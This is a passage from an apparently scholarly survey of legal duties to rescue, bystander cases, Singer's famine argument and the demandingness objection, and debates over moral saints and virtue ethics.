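Epstein's $10 example makes the same point as Macaulay's copper coin. It will worry only readers who think a law demanding the $10 would be unjust, and most governments already tax their citizens, partly to keep strangers alive. Evidence from Germany and France also counts against the claim that the duty would spread. Both countries have had rescue laws since before the end of the Second World War, and neither has used them to prosecute people for not giving to famine relief.

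In *The Case for a Duty to Rescue*, the Canadian legal theorist Ernest Weinrib (1980) tried to supply the missing principle. He argued that the law is generally right not to force people to benefit one another, because they should be free to bargain over what they provide, but that there is no bargaining worth protecting while someone drowns. A drowning person also can't wait for a government agency, as a poor person can, at least in principle. Poverty calls for institutions that can spread the burden fairly, while the burden of an emergency falls on whoever happens to be there. Weinrib therefore limited the duty to emergencies in which rescue is easy. This explains why the law may require people to throw the rope but not to give the $10. A starving child can't wait either, so the argument works fully only where some institution exists that could be feeding her.

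In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg answered the complaint that nobody can draw the line between rescues the law should require and those it shouldn't. He suggested separating rescues that are clearly too burdensome for the rescuer, those that clearly involve almost no burden, and the many uncertain ones in between. He thought courts should convict only people who fail to attempt a rescue in the second group, and give everyone else the benefit of the doubt. Lawmakers then don't need to know exactly how many rupees are too many. The weakness is that this confines the law to cases like Bentham's puddle, where hardly anyone needs a law to know what to do.

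Epstein's point about causation is more difficult. Kleinig says that a person lets something happen when he knows that events under way will end in harm, has the ability and opportunity to stop them, and fails to. In his example, a hunter's bullet ricochets off a rock and grazes a man, who is stunned and falls face down in a puddle. The hunter sees him fall and leaves him there. If the man drowns, people will say that the hunter let him drown. Bentham's passer-by fits the definition equally well, although he set nothing in motion. But Kleinig also says that not doing something counts as a *failure* to do it only if others could reasonably expect it, for instance because morality requires it. So the idea of letting someone die already includes a judgement about what the person ought to have done, and it can't show independently that he had a duty. Mill's harm principle raised the same problem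 with the neighbour's silence. Once everyone agrees that the neighbour should have phoned, it matters much less whether he "caused" anything.

### The witness who changes his mind

In *Duties to Rescue and the Anticooperative Effects of Law* (1999), the American law professor Eugene Volokh set aside questions of principle and asked how a rescue law would change what witnesses to crimes do. He described five kinds of bystander. The Good Samaritan calls the police without any legal duty to do so. The Hopelessly Bad Samaritan doesn't call even if the law requires it. The Legally Swayable Samaritan calls only because the law requires it. The Delayed Samaritan panics or hesitates, then wants to come forward a day later. The Passive Samaritan never comes forward but will answer truthfully if a detective asks.

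A rescue law can give a witness a reason to protect a criminal. Suppose a neighbour across the street sees a man pour petrol through a family's letterbox and light it. The neighbour is frightened and does nothing. The next morning the police knock on every door. Without a rescue law, he can tell them what he saw and feel ashamed. With one, telling them means confessing to a crime, while saying he was asleep is almost perfectly safe because nobody else knows he was at the window.

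Volokh considered several objections:

- *Few people know about these laws.* Then few people will keep quiet because of them, but few will phone because of them either.
- *Prosecutors would not charge a witness who came forward late.* A frightened witness may not trust them to be merciful. And if everyone expects them to be, the threat will not make anyone phone promptly.
- *Prosecutors can offer immunity.* They can offer it only to witnesses they know about, and a defence lawyer will then tell the jury that the witness got a deal in exchange for his testimony.
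- *Prosecutors can use the threat of a charge to make reluctant witnesses talk.* Without the witness's own account they can seldom prove that he was there and understood what he saw.

Letting victims sue would make matters worse, since a witness may fear losing his house more than paying a small fine. Volokh's argument depends on how easily a witness can hide. Requiring doctors to report gunshot wounds can work, because hospitals keep records and the patient may talk.

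Volokh was less hostile to his colleague Peter Arenella's idea of a "second chance" defence for anyone who later volunteers information or answers police questions honestly. This would turn the duty to report promptly into something closer to a duty to cooperate, which witnesses under subpoena already have. It would also remove most of the harm Volokh described.

Volokh was guessing when he wrote that few people would be Legally Swayable and that the number of silenced witnesses "could be quite substantial". He had no data, and nobody had measured either effect. He also noted that his argument does little to address accidents and natural disasters, where there is no criminal to catch and a report the next day is usually useless. It therefore does not affect Bentham's three cases, the Essen bank or most house fires.

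### How often do strangers refuse to help?

In *Rescue Without Law* (2006), David Hyman, an American professor of law and medicine, counted only the rescues and refusals to rescue that he could verify. He drew on more than twenty sources, including newspaper reports and the records of the Carnegie Hero Fund, which gives medals to civilians who risk their lives to save others. He counted risky rescues, which no statute requires, separately from safe ones.

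David Hyman found about 1,200 verified rescues a year in the United States and fewer than two verified cases of people refusing to attempt a safe rescue, a ratio of roughly 740 to 1. More than 200 of the yearly rescues were dangerous to the rescuer. About seventy people died trying to save someone for every person who died because bystanders refused to help. By these figures, Americans are, if anything, too willing to risk their lives for strangers.

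The sources are far from a random sample. A woman who pulls a child from a river may get into the local newspaper and be nominated for a medal, while a man who walks past a drunk in a puddle at night leaves no record unless someone saw him, since he has every reason not to mention it. This inflates the ratio of rescues to refusals. But a witnessed refusal is shocking enough to make national news, while thousands of people phone the fire brigade every year without anybody writing about it, which lowers the ratio. Even if Hyman recorded every rescue and missed 99 of every 100 refusals, rescues would still outnumber refusals by more than seven to one. The exact figure means little, but the data are hard to reconcile with a country full of Bad Samaritans.

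Hyman also compared Vermont, Rhode Island and Minnesota before and after their statutes. He found no detectable change in rescues, refusals or accidental deaths, and no prosecutions for breaking the general duty to help. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the three states are among the smallest in the country, and if refusals are as rare as he says, even a law that prevented half of them would not visibly change the statistics. The comparison does rule out a large benefit.

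Zachary Kaufman, another American law professor, has collected a wider range of laws in *Bad Samaritan Laws*, an online database of more than 200 past, present and proposed statutes from around the world that require people either to intervene or to notify the authorities. His article *Protectors of Predators or Prey* (2019) counted such laws in 29 American states, many more than earlier scholars had supposed. Most require people to report particular crimes, such as sexual offences against children, and do not create a general duty to help. Like Hyman, he found that prosecutors seldom, if ever, use them. Hyman considers the laws unnecessary because people help anyway, whereas Kaufman thinks they are too weak and inconsistent. Kaufman wants clearer duties to report sexual crimes, and rewards for people who come forward. He would exempt witnesses who would incriminate themselves by reporting,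 which partly meets Volokh's objection.

The rescuers Hyman studied mostly saved people from water, fire and traffic, where the danger is obvious and the rescuer is treated as a hero. Kaufman is concerned with crimes that colleagues, friends and relatives know about for years. People have more reason to keep quiet about a respected coach's crimes than to ignore a drowning child, so Hyman's reassuring numbers may not apply to the crimes Kaufman discusses. But the late witnesses Volokh describes matter most in these cases, because the offender is likely to reoffend.

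### Bystanders and companions since 2017

In July 2017 five teenagers in Cocoa, Florida, filmed a man drowning in a pond, laughing and telling him that nobody was going to help. None of them phoned for help, and his body stayed in the water for days. Nearly a year later the local prosecutor announced that he could not charge them, because Florida had no law that required them to act. The case is a clear example of what supporters of rescue laws want to punish. The teenagers knew what was happening and could have called for help safely and for free on the phones they were holding. Because the drowning was an accident, there was also no criminal for a late witness to identify. As Hyman points out, such cases are extremely rare, but rarity is a weak reason to leave them unpunished.

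American prosecutors have had more success against people with a special role. In 2022 a federal jury convicted three Minneapolis police officers of depriving George Floyd of medical care while their colleague Derek Chauvin knelt on his neck in May 2020, and two of them of failing to stop Chauvin. All three received prison sentences. In France, the general duty to rescue applies to officials and private citizens alike. Investigators there charged several military personnel in 2023 with failing to help people in danger, after at least 27 migrants died when their boat sank in the Channel in November 2021. The migrants had repeatedly called the emergency services.

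Britain has also preferred duties that come with a job. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, included a duty for people who work with children in England to report child sexual abuse. The bill made it a crime to obstruct such a report, but not to fail to make one. A teacher who hesitates for a month can therefore still report the abuse without admitting to a crime.

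Courts have meanwhile had to decide how far a special role extends. In January 2025 a 33-year-old woman froze to death just below the summit of the Grossglockner, Austria's highest mountain, after her boyfriend went on without her during the night. He said he had gone to fetch help. He was a far more experienced climber, and prosecutors charged him with grossly negligent manslaughter, a much more serious offence than failing to help a stranger, arguing that he had planned the climb and was in effect her guide. In February 2026 a court in Innsbruck convicted him and gave him a suspended prison sentence and a fine. Macaulay would have punished a guide who let a traveller walk into a swollen river, but that guide was under contract, unlike the boyfriend.

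## How much must we give? Singer and the demandingness objection, 1972 to 2026

Rescue laws punish people who step over a dying man in a bank lobby, but not people who ignore a famine. In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that there is no important moral difference between these two failures to help. If he was right, most people in rich countries do something seriously wrong whenever they buy things they don't need, although hardly anyone blames them.

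### The child in the pond

Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned about nine million people from East Bengal into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, or about £52 each. Donors had so far given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, while its share of the unrecoverable development costs of Concorde, a supersonic airliner, had already passed £275 million.

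His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving away money that they would otherwise spend on much less important things.
4. They therefore ought to give the money away, and it is wrong not to.

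Most of the philosophical dispute concerns the second premise, since few people reject the first and the third is a claim about what aid can do. Singer illustrated the second with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in and save the child, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with a death.

Singer stated a strong and a moderate version of the second premise. The strong version, stated above, requires people to keep giving until giving another pound would hurt them or their dependants as much as it would help a refugee. By then they would be almost as poor as the refugees. The moderate version requires us to prevent something *very* bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. A parent who thinks a family holiday is morally significant could keep it under the moderate version, but under the strong version only if it mattered about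 as much as the lives the money could save. Singer thought the strong version correct, but he argued that following even the moderate one would transform rich societies, since nobody sacrifices anything morally significant by wearing old clothes instead of buying fashionable new ones.

Singer's pond example supports only the moderate version of his principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that an example supporting the strong version would need a rescuer who had to lose both legs to save the child, or die to save two children, and that people do not generally agree that anyone must do that.

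Singer also answered Urmson, who had argued that duties must be within ordinary people's capacity. He accepted that a society can survive without helping foreigners but not without forbidding murder. He thought this explained, but did not justify, treating famine relief as charity, since the foreigners' deaths matter whether or not they threaten the society. He also argued that what people can manage depends partly on what those around them do. Giving away half one's income, for example, seems absurd in a society that considers five per cent very generous. Whether stern demands reduce giving is an empirical question, and Singer thought the answer affects only what we should demand of others, not what each of us ought to do.

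### Is famine relief like the pond?

Someone can accept the duty to save the child and still deny the duty to give, if some difference between the cases matters morally. One way to look for such a difference is to change the pond case one feature at a time.

The refugees are far away, but distance doesn't seem to cancel a duty to help. Suppose a man in London, watching a live camera on an Australian beach, sees a child go under and can alert the lifeguards by pressing a button on his screen. He clearly ought to press it. Some philosophers, including Frances Kamm, still think that distance weakens a duty. Singer allowed that distance once mattered because people could not know what strangers abroad needed or get it to them, but he thought that aid workers on the spot had removed this excuse. Nobody has a duty to fund a charity that wastes its money, but there may be other charities that don't.

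Donors also don't know whom they will save. Suppose fog covers the pond, several children are shouting, and the passer-by can push out one raft that will save whichever child reaches it. He will never know which child would have drowned, but he still ought to push it out.

Singer argued that the number of other people who could help the refugees doesn't reduce what each person owes. He thought it absurd that the passer-by would owe the child less if other people were standing round the pond doing nothing. A more careful objection is that if everyone in similar circumstances gave £5, the refugees would have enough, so nobody has to give more than £5. Singer replied that this shows only that nobody would have to give more *if* everyone else gave £5, and not everyone will. He agreed that people owe less when they can expect others to give, because less is then needed.

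The most serious difference is that the passer-by saves one child and goes home, while donors never run out of people to save. Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, explains how a small duty grows into an enormous one. If I can save a life at trivial cost, I must. Once I have done so, I can save another at trivial cost, so I must do that too. Each step looks as compelling as the first, but together they may take nearly everything I have.

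Cullity shows that letting people give their own interests extra weight doesn't solve the problem. Even someone who may count her own interests a thousand times as heavily as a stranger's ought to give up a cup of coffee to save a life, and then the next cup. She may stop only when she is so poor that the next cup matters a great deal to her.

Cullity finds the same pattern in duties that have nothing to do with charity. Most people accept small limits on their freedom to spare others large ones, which is why nobody may play deafening music all night. But exhaust fumes keep people who are very sensitive to them indoors, and crowded streets do the same to people terrified of crowds. If we had to accept every small restriction that would free someone else from a great one, we would have little freedom left, so we need to know when small demands stop adding up here too.

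In earlier work Cullity offered an answer based on what we help people for. Suppose it is wrong for me to spend £1,000 on concerts and books when I could give it to the poor. It would then seem equally wrong for the people I help to spend it that way. But nobody can have a duty to help others do wrong, so some spending of this kind must be permissible for everyone. The philosopher Richard Arneson objected that pleasure is good for the person who has it even if it was wrong to pursue it, and that £1,000 buys more good for a poor person than for a rich one, so giving it away still does more good. His objection removes the contradiction but leaves the odd result that, as long as anyone is in greater need, people ought to give others enjoyments that the others ought to give up in turn.

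Rescuing people and giving to charity may also be separate duties. Suppose a woman passes a drowning child on her way to make a donation that will save two lives, but only if she doesn't stop. If both acts fell under one duty to save as many lives as possible, she should walk on. Many people think she should stop, and Fiona Woollard and other philosophers infer that the duty to rescue is distinct from the duty to give, and stronger. Singer's supporters can reply that a child in front of us moves us more than distant strangers do, and that this is the bias he wanted to correct. Even if Woollard is right, she has shown only that the duty to give is less strict than the duty to rescue, which hardly excuses giving nothing.

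### What the demandingness objection claims

*Act consequentialism* holds that the right act is always the one with the best outcome, counting everyone equally. Bentham's private ethics was an early version. The theory goes further than Singer's principle, which covers only preventing bad things. On this theory, it is wrong to spend an evening watching television if one could do more good at a food bank, and wrong to go to the food bank if one could do still more good delivering medicine abroad.

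The *demandingness objection* is that a moral theory is false if it requires too much sacrifice. It applies to a theory that makes it wrong to refuse any sacrifice that would benefit others even slightly more than it would harm the person making it. According to the objection, some of those sacrifices are admirable but not duties, so the theory is mistaken about what duty requires.

Sobel, in *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, motivates the objection with Harriet Tubman, who escaped from slavery in Maryland and went back between 13 and 19 times, rescuing between 70 and 300 people. She had seizures from a childhood head injury, and there were rewards for her capture. She could probably have made one more journey, and she might have freed more people by going where escape was easier instead of where her family lived. Act consequentialism therefore seems to imply that she acted wrongly,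 and it would be outrageous to tell her so. Her case is strong evidence that duty requires less than the best a person can do, but much weaker evidence that people who give nothing have done enough, because they do far less than she did.

Critics also complain that consequentialism *permits* too much. If killing one innocent person would save two, the theory permits the killing and even requires it. That act is horrifying, whereas the acts at issue in the demandingness objection are usually heroic, and people object only to being required to do them.

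In 1973 Bernard Williams made a related objection, the *integrity* objection, which philosophers often confuse with the demandingness objection. He imagined George, a chemist who is opposed to chemical and biological weapons. George is offered a job developing them, and if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and get further. Consequentialism implies that George should accept. Williams found this absurd, because it requires George to treat the commitments that make him who he is as no more important than anyone else's projects. The two objections differ because George thinks taking the job would be wrong, not merely more than anyone can ask of him. The demandingness objection also applies when no deep commitment is at stake. A theory that never let a man sleep late on Sunday would seem to ask too much, even though his integrity doesn't depend on sleeping late.

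The British philosopher W. D. Ross shows why these objections are separate. In 1930 he argued that we have several independent duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, so on his view George may have a duty to refuse, and nobody may kill one person simply to save two. But Ross also held that we must do as much good as we can when no other duty stands in the way. If the stairs are clear and the neighbour has not promised anyone to stay out of the burning house, Ross's theory requires him to go in. The demandingness objection therefore applies to Ross as well as to consequentialists.

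### Less than it seems, or as much as it seems?

Some defenders of consequentialism answer that it demands less than critics suppose. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, argued that people usually do the most good by looking after those they know best, because they know what those people need. Others point out that someone who never rests or sees friends will burn out and help less. A more elaborate reply holds that people who calculate the best outcome each time often get it wrong, so they should follow simpler rules they can keep.

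All of this is partly true, but it doesn't reduce the demands by nearly enough. Nobody needs special knowledge to see that $1,000 would do more for starving people than for a comfortable family. A person who could give away a third of her income without burning out would still have to do so. The point about simpler rules changes only how people should make decisions. Every act that falls short of the best is still wrong, though perhaps not blameworthy. A consequentialist can therefore praise Tubman, and even say it would be wrong to criticise her, but still has to believe she ought to have done more.

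The bolder reply is that the theory is right to demand a great deal. Singer saw no reason to count his conclusion against his argument when it could equally count against our ordinary standards. Shelly Kagan argued that nobody has justified a limit on the duty to do good. Another version of the reply is that well-off people who say morality cannot require so much are defending their own advantages.

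That suspicion is reasonable when people are judging what they owe. It is less reasonable when they refuse to condemn Tubman, who was poor and had already done far more than they had. Singer's reply is much more convincing when the sacrifice is small than when it is life or health. His pond example is convincing because the rescuer loses so little.

### Joe's kidney and Sally's life

Sobel (2007), in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, asks why the objection counts only the giver's losses. In his example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Most people think it would be too demanding to require Joe to give her a kidney. But if morality lets Joe refuse, Sally loses her life, which is a much greater loss than a kidney. If the size of the loss were what mattered, Sally would have a stronger complaint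 than Joe.

To explain why only Joe's complaint counts, critics have to say that the losses a morality *requires* people to bear matter more than the losses it *allows* to befall them. Consequentialists deny this, so anyone who accepts it has already rejected consequentialism, and the demandingness objection adds no further reason to reject it. Sobel notes that the losses from giving usually fall on the best-off people and the losses from not giving on the worst-off, which makes it more surprising that critics count only the losses from giving.

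The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that a demand is always a demand on someone. Joe has the duty, so what matters is the burden it places on him. Sally's death is terrible, but it doesn't result from her complying with any moral requirement. Woollard adds that this matters because morality should be something people can reasonably be expected to choose to follow, and only the burdens of following it affect whether that expectation is reasonable.

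Sobel replies with another kidney case. Suppose Sally could save herself by taking Joe's kidney by force. Nearly everyone thinks she may not, even if she will die without it. If a heavy burden were enough to release someone from a duty, Sally would be released from hers. To forbid Sally from taking the kidney while allowing Joe to refuse to give it, critics have to say that harming people is worse than failing to help them. The burden on Joe therefore cannot by itself explain why he may refuse.

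Sobel is right about that, but he is arguing against people who think the objection gives the fundamental reason to reject consequentialism. The objection can still be used more modestly. If Tubman plainly did nothing wrong by stopping when she did, a theory that implies otherwise has a problem, even if the explanation turns out to be the difference between harming and not helping.

### One donor among a hundred

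Many philosophers accept some duty to give but have proposed less demanding versions of it. An example shows how much these versions differ. Suppose 900 refugees will die this year unless somebody pays £100 for each of them, or £90,000 in all. A hundred people, each with an income of £40,000, could help, but 99 of them give nothing. The remaining person is Ruth.

When Ruth gives a refugee her first £100, she loses about a ten-thousandth as much wellbeing as the refugee gains. Each further £100 hurts her more as she gets poorer. Her loss is a hundredth of the refugee's gain when she has given £15,000, a tenth at £24,000, and equal to it at £30,000, when she can barely keep herself alive.

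| Rule | Ruth pays | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Give until the next payment would cost you as much as it helps | £30,000 | 300 |
| Do at least two-thirds of the most good you can | £20,000 | 200 |
| Give while each payment does at least 100 times as much good as it costs you | £15,000 | 150 |
| Do the most good you can without an excessive burden, here set at £8,000 | £8,000 | 80 |
| Give at least a tenth of your income | £4,000 | 40 |
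| Follow the rule that would work best if 90 people in 100 accepted it | £1,000 | 10 |
| Give what you would owe if everyone gave their share | £900 | 9 |

The top row is act consequentialism, and Singer's strong principle gives the same answer in this case. His moderate principle gives no definite figure, because the answer depends on which of Ruth's losses count as morally significant.

*Satisficing* theories require people to do enough good, not the most they can. The American philosopher Michael Slote developed the best-known version. If "enough" means two-thirds of the best result available, Ruth still owes half her income. The rule is also too lax when doing good requires no sacrifice. If a bank clerk could release £90,000 of donations by typing in the amount, the rule would allow him to type £60,000 and let 300 people die. If "enough" means an outcome that is good in absolute terms,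 say one in which 800 refugees survive, Ruth can't achieve it alone and has to do her best, which again means giving £30,000. If other people had already saved 800, she would owe the remaining hundred nothing, however little it cost to save them. Slote's rule fails because it considers only how much good people do, not how much they sacrifice to do it.

Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, discusses a better version by Richard Yetter Chappell, which puts a ceiling on the burden instead. Under it, Ruth has to do as much good as she can with £8,000, and anything more is optional. But suppose a warehouse that is closing down offers to feed all 900 refugees for £8,100. That is over the ceiling, so Ruth may spend £8,000 and save eighty. Weber thinks no fixed ceiling can be right. If I am stuck on a railway track and can save myself only by blowing up a crowded train, I have to let the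 train kill me, and no burden is greater than that. He also thinks the rule is too strict about small burdens. Suppose I could please my elderly neighbour a little by taking over a spare bouquet, but it is raining and my chair is comfortable. Chappell's rule makes it wrong to stay in the chair, but Weber thinks nobody deserves blame for that.

He proposes comparing the two things directly. For any two acts, one more burdensome and also better than the other, he calculates:

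(good done by the costlier act − good done by the cheaper act) ÷ (burden of the costlier act − burden of the cheaper act)

If the result is above a set threshold, the less demanding act is wrong. With a threshold of 100, Ruth pays £15,000. This *ratio satisficing* handles the warehouse case easily, because the last £100 would save 820 more people. It also excuses the man in the chair and forbids blowing up the train. But Weber doesn't fix the threshold. At 10, Ruth owes £24,000, and at something over 10,000 she owes nothing. People will probably choose the figure by asking how much it seems reasonable for someone like Ruth to pay, which is what they wanted to learn from the theory.

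Weber considers requiring less of people who have already sacrificed a lot, a "bulk discount" that he takes from the philosopher Ulla Wessels. He decides it is unnecessary because money matters more to people the less they have, so the rule will eventually stop requiring Ruth to give anyway. But it stops only after she has given away more than a third of her income, so Cullity's problem of repetition is reduced but not solved.

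In *Rethinking Demandingness*, Case (2016) doubts that satisficing helps even when it requires a plausible amount. He gives the example of a burdensome law that nobody enforces and everyone knows to be useless. The law makes severe demands on paper, but nobody worries about it because it gives people no real reason to do anything. He argues that consequentialism troubles people because it claims they have most reason to make huge sacrifices. If Ruth still has most reason to give £30,000, permission to stop at £20,000 is little comfort. Weber, like Mill, ties moral wrongness to deserving blame, so for him the permission is real. Ruth would be choosing a worse act by stopping there, but nobody could rightly reproach her.

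Liam Murphy, an American legal philosopher, thinks the complaint about excessive demands does little more than defend how people already live. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy (2000) argues that utilitarianism's real fault is that it makes people who do their duty also take on the share of people who don't. He sees doing good as a joint project, and holds that nobody has to give more than they would if everyone did their part. Ruth's share of £90,000 is £900, so on his view she may stop after saving nine people.

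The result is hard to accept, because a tenth refugee would live if Ruth paid another £100. It also depends strangely on people who do nothing. If Ruth were the only person able to help, her share would be the full £30,000. Because 99 others could help but refuse to give anything, she owes £29,100 less. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) points out that the refugees suffer from those people's failings too, and far more than Ruth would.

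Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, describes two passers-by, Jane and John, who find two children drowning. Each ought to save one, but John refuses. Murphy accepts that Jane may then leave the second child to drown, but denies that a rule requiring her to save both would be unfair in the ordinary sense, since everyone faces the same requirement. Horton argues that it would be unfair, because a shared burden should fall on everyone who ought to help and not only on those who do. But he treats this unfairness as a reason to be weighed against others. It is trivial beside a child's life when the rescue requires little sacrifice from Jane, and it counts for more as the extra sacrifice grows. On this view Ruth has to save the tenth refugee, and probably the fiftieth, but at some point she can say that she has done enough of other people's duty. Horton does not say where that point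 is, but his version avoids Murphy's worst result and still explains why Ruth has a grievance against the other 99.

*Rule consequentialism* judges acts by rules, and rules by what would happen if people generally accepted them. The best-known modern version is Brad Hooker's, set out in his book *Ideal Code, Real World*. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hooker holds that an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would be expected to produce the most well-being, with some priority for the worst off, if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalised it. The calculation includes the burden of teaching the code, which is heavy when the rules are very demanding.

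If the overwhelming majority means 90 per cent, as Hooker suggests, 90 donors would have to raise £90,000, so the rule is to give £1,000, with which Ruth saves ten people. But the figure depends heavily on the percentage. If half the donors accepted the rule, each would owe £1,800, and if only Ruth did, she would again owe £30,000. The rule that most people obey may also not be the most effective. Eighty people who each gave £1,000 would raise £80,000, which is too little, while thirty who each gave £4,000 would raise £120,000.

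Hooker's code also includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters. The deaths of 890 refugees look like a disaster, and if the rule applies, Ruth's duty to give £1,000 may become a duty to give nearly everything. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, examines whether Hooker can avoid this without putting a counterintuitive limit on the duty to help. The difficulty arises because Hooker chooses the rules for a world where, unlike in Ruth's, most people follow them.

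Other philosophers avoid saying exactly where the duty ends. MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord (2018), in *Giving isn't demanding*, argue only that most middle-class people in rich countries ought to use at least ten per cent of their income to improve other people's lives effectively. They think this is so little to ask that the demandingness objection has no force against it. Aloyo (2023), in *Effective altruism, tithing, and a principle of progressive giving*, proposes a progressive principle in place of a flat tenth. Singer's essay inspired Toby Ord and William MacAskill to found the charity Giving What We Can, which reports that 11,189 people have pledged to give a tenth of their income.

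A tenth of Ruth's income is £4,000, which saves forty people. It is more than four times her fair share, and someone on £40,000 can usually afford it. But MacAskill and colleagues treat a tenth as a minimum. Saving a forty-first refugee would cost Ruth another £100, and under their principle it remains open whether she may refuse.

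## Moral saints, heroes and virtue, 1958 to 2026

People who argue about how much Ruth must give treat morality rather like a legal code, with duties that one either meets or breaches. They also tend to assume that someone who does more than her duty leads a better life as a result. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe attacked the legal model in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), published the same year as Urmson's article. The American philosopher Susan Wolf denied in *Moral Saints* (1982) that a morally perfect life is the best one to aim at.

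### Anscombe and the missing lawgiver

Anscombe wanted philosophers to stop using the ideas of moral obligation and moral duty, if they could. "Ought" has an ordinary use, as when we say that a machine ought to be oiled because it runs badly without oil. In its special moral use, she thought, the word suggests a verdict, like a court's finding of guilt. She traced this use to Christianity, which took from the Torah the belief that God requires virtue by law. Many people later stopped believing in a divine lawgiver but kept talking about being bound, permitted and excused. She compared them to people who had abolished and forgotten the criminal courts but still called one another criminals.

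Anscombe doubted that anything could replace the divine lawgiver. A society's norms can be bad, and a man's conscience may tell him to do vile things. She also thought Kant's idea of legislating for oneself absurd, because a legislator needs power over those who obey. Her objections to norms and conscience also apply to Mill's account of wrongness, since two of its three sanctions are public opinion and conscience. Mill could answer that he meant deserved penalties, not those a corrupt society imposes. But he would then have to say why an act deserves a penalty, and Anscombe would expect the answer to be that it was unjust or cruel, which makes the word "wrong" unnecessary.

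Anscombe recommended using such specific words, as Aristotle did. A neighbour who watches the fire and phones nobody is callous, but one who phones and stays out of the flames is not a coward, because courage doesn't require walking into probable death. This approach deals with the fire without mentioning duty. It works less well for Ruth, because "mean" and "generous" come in degrees, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether stopping at £4,000 is mean. Anscombe still thought that having an innocent man punished is unjust whatever good might come of it, so she wasn't trying to make morality more lenient.

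Other philosophers later developed *virtue ethics*, which starts from what a good person is like rather than from duties or outcomes. *Absolute Prohibitions without Divine Promises* (2010) notes that a standard Oxford collection on the subject takes her essay as its starting point.

### Wolf's two saints

Wolf defined a *moral saint* as a person whose every action is as morally good as possible, and said she was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were saints. She described two kinds. The *loving saint* is happy when other people are happy, and gladly gives up everything else. The *rational saint* wants what most people want but sacrifices it out of duty, and feels the loss.

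Saints give up some interests for lack of time. A person who spends every hour healing the sick or raising money for Oxfam isn't reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving his backhand. Other interests conflict with a saint's attitudes. A saint has to look for the best in people, so he can't cultivate a sarcastic wit, and he could never justify the labour that goes into a duck pâté in pastry while others need help. Wolf allowed for lucky exceptions, such as when being good at golf secures a big donation, but the saint can't encourage an interest in golf for its own sake.

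An Olympic swimmer also gives up most other things, but few people find that disturbing. Wolf explained the difference by saying that the swimmer has one desire that is much stronger than her others, whereas the saint gives his wish to be as good as possible authority over all his other desires and uses it to decide which ones he may act on. She doubted that a loving saint who could give up a fishing trip without regret knew what it was to love fishing. She suspected that a rational saint who loved fishing but never went had a fear of damnation or some form of self-hatred.

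A utilitarian saint might allow herself a few hours of music a week because it helps her work better. Wolf thought this would not help much, since the saint must be ready to give up music as soon as it stops serving the general happiness. People who grow roses because roses are beautiful care about them more directly.

Wolf thought it absurd to deny that Mother Teresa was morally better than Katharine Hepburn, but just as reasonable to take Hepburn as a model. She argued that people judge lives both morally and from the *point of view of individual perfection*, which concerns what kinds of person it is good to be. In her view, neither overrides the other, and "a person may be perfectly wonderful without being perfectly moral". She did not conclude that saints are bad or that the moral theories are false, but she inferred that any plausible moral theory needs room for conduct beyond duty.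 She rejected the alternative of counting wit and style as moral virtues, partly because it would be wrong to blame people for lacking taste. P. F. Strawson had expressed a similar view in *Social Morality and Individual Ideal*, calling it intolerable to hold that the ideal life should follow the same pattern for everyone.

Singer could accept nearly all of this. He might say that playing the oboe well is admirable, but that it is still wrong to keep practising while a child drowns nearby. Wolf gives people good reasons for not wanting to be saints, but those reasons don't show how much time or money someone may spend on the oboe when it could save a life.

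### Schweitzer's piano and Farmer's jokes

Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replied that actual saints are unlike the people Wolf describes. St Francis was eccentric, Gandhi offended many people by telling the truth, and hardly anyone found either of them dull. Adams thought Wolf was wrong to assume that a perfect person must make every act as good as possible. Taking a half-hour nap, for example, doesn't reveal a moral flaw. Albert Schweitzer, who ran a hospital in Africa, kept a piano there and played it even before he realised it would help him raise money.

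Adams explained the difference by religion. Wolf's saint faces endless needs with limited means, but religious saints trust that God's goodness is enough for every need, so they have time for things that aren't necessary. Someone who doesn't believe in God can't relax on those grounds. Adams conceded that Gandhi could hardly have also been a world-class violinist, though he thought Bach might have been a different kind of saint.

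*What Moral Saints Look Like* (Carbonell, 2009) uses Paul Farmer, a Harvard doctor who died in 2022, as an example of a moral saint that doesn't depend on theology. Farmer founded clinics for some of the world's poorest patients. He took no salary, slept about four hours a night and walked for hours to reach patients in rural Haiti. He also swore, bribed soldiers at checkpoints, called his patients "the shafted", and gave a homeless alcoholic a gift-wrapped six-pack of beer for Christmas. People sought out his company, though some felt guilty around him. Carbonell thought Farmer's obsession didn't put people off because it was with his patients rather than his own goodness.

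She also argued that Wolf's saint would defeat his own purposes, because anyone who is always patient and never thinks badly of others will trust the wrong people and won't shame a negligent official into acting.

These replies correct the picture of saints as bland, but partly by changing Wolf's definition of a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. Farmer did not meet that definition, since he gave away a six-pack that he could have exchanged for medicine, and Wolf had said at the outset that she didn't know whether any moral saints existed. Her point about time also still holds. Farmer had little time to himself, and although he enjoyed action films and celebrity magazines, he could not have become a serious oboist.

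### Interviews with rescuers and exemplars

Social scientists have asked people of this kind how they saw their actions. Samuel and Pearl Oliner published the best-known study of people who saved Jews from the Nazis, *The Altruistic Personality*, in 1988. Their team interviewed 406 rescuers and, for comparison, 126 people of similar age, sex, education and region who had not been rescuers. About two-thirds of the rescuers had first helped because somebody asked them to.

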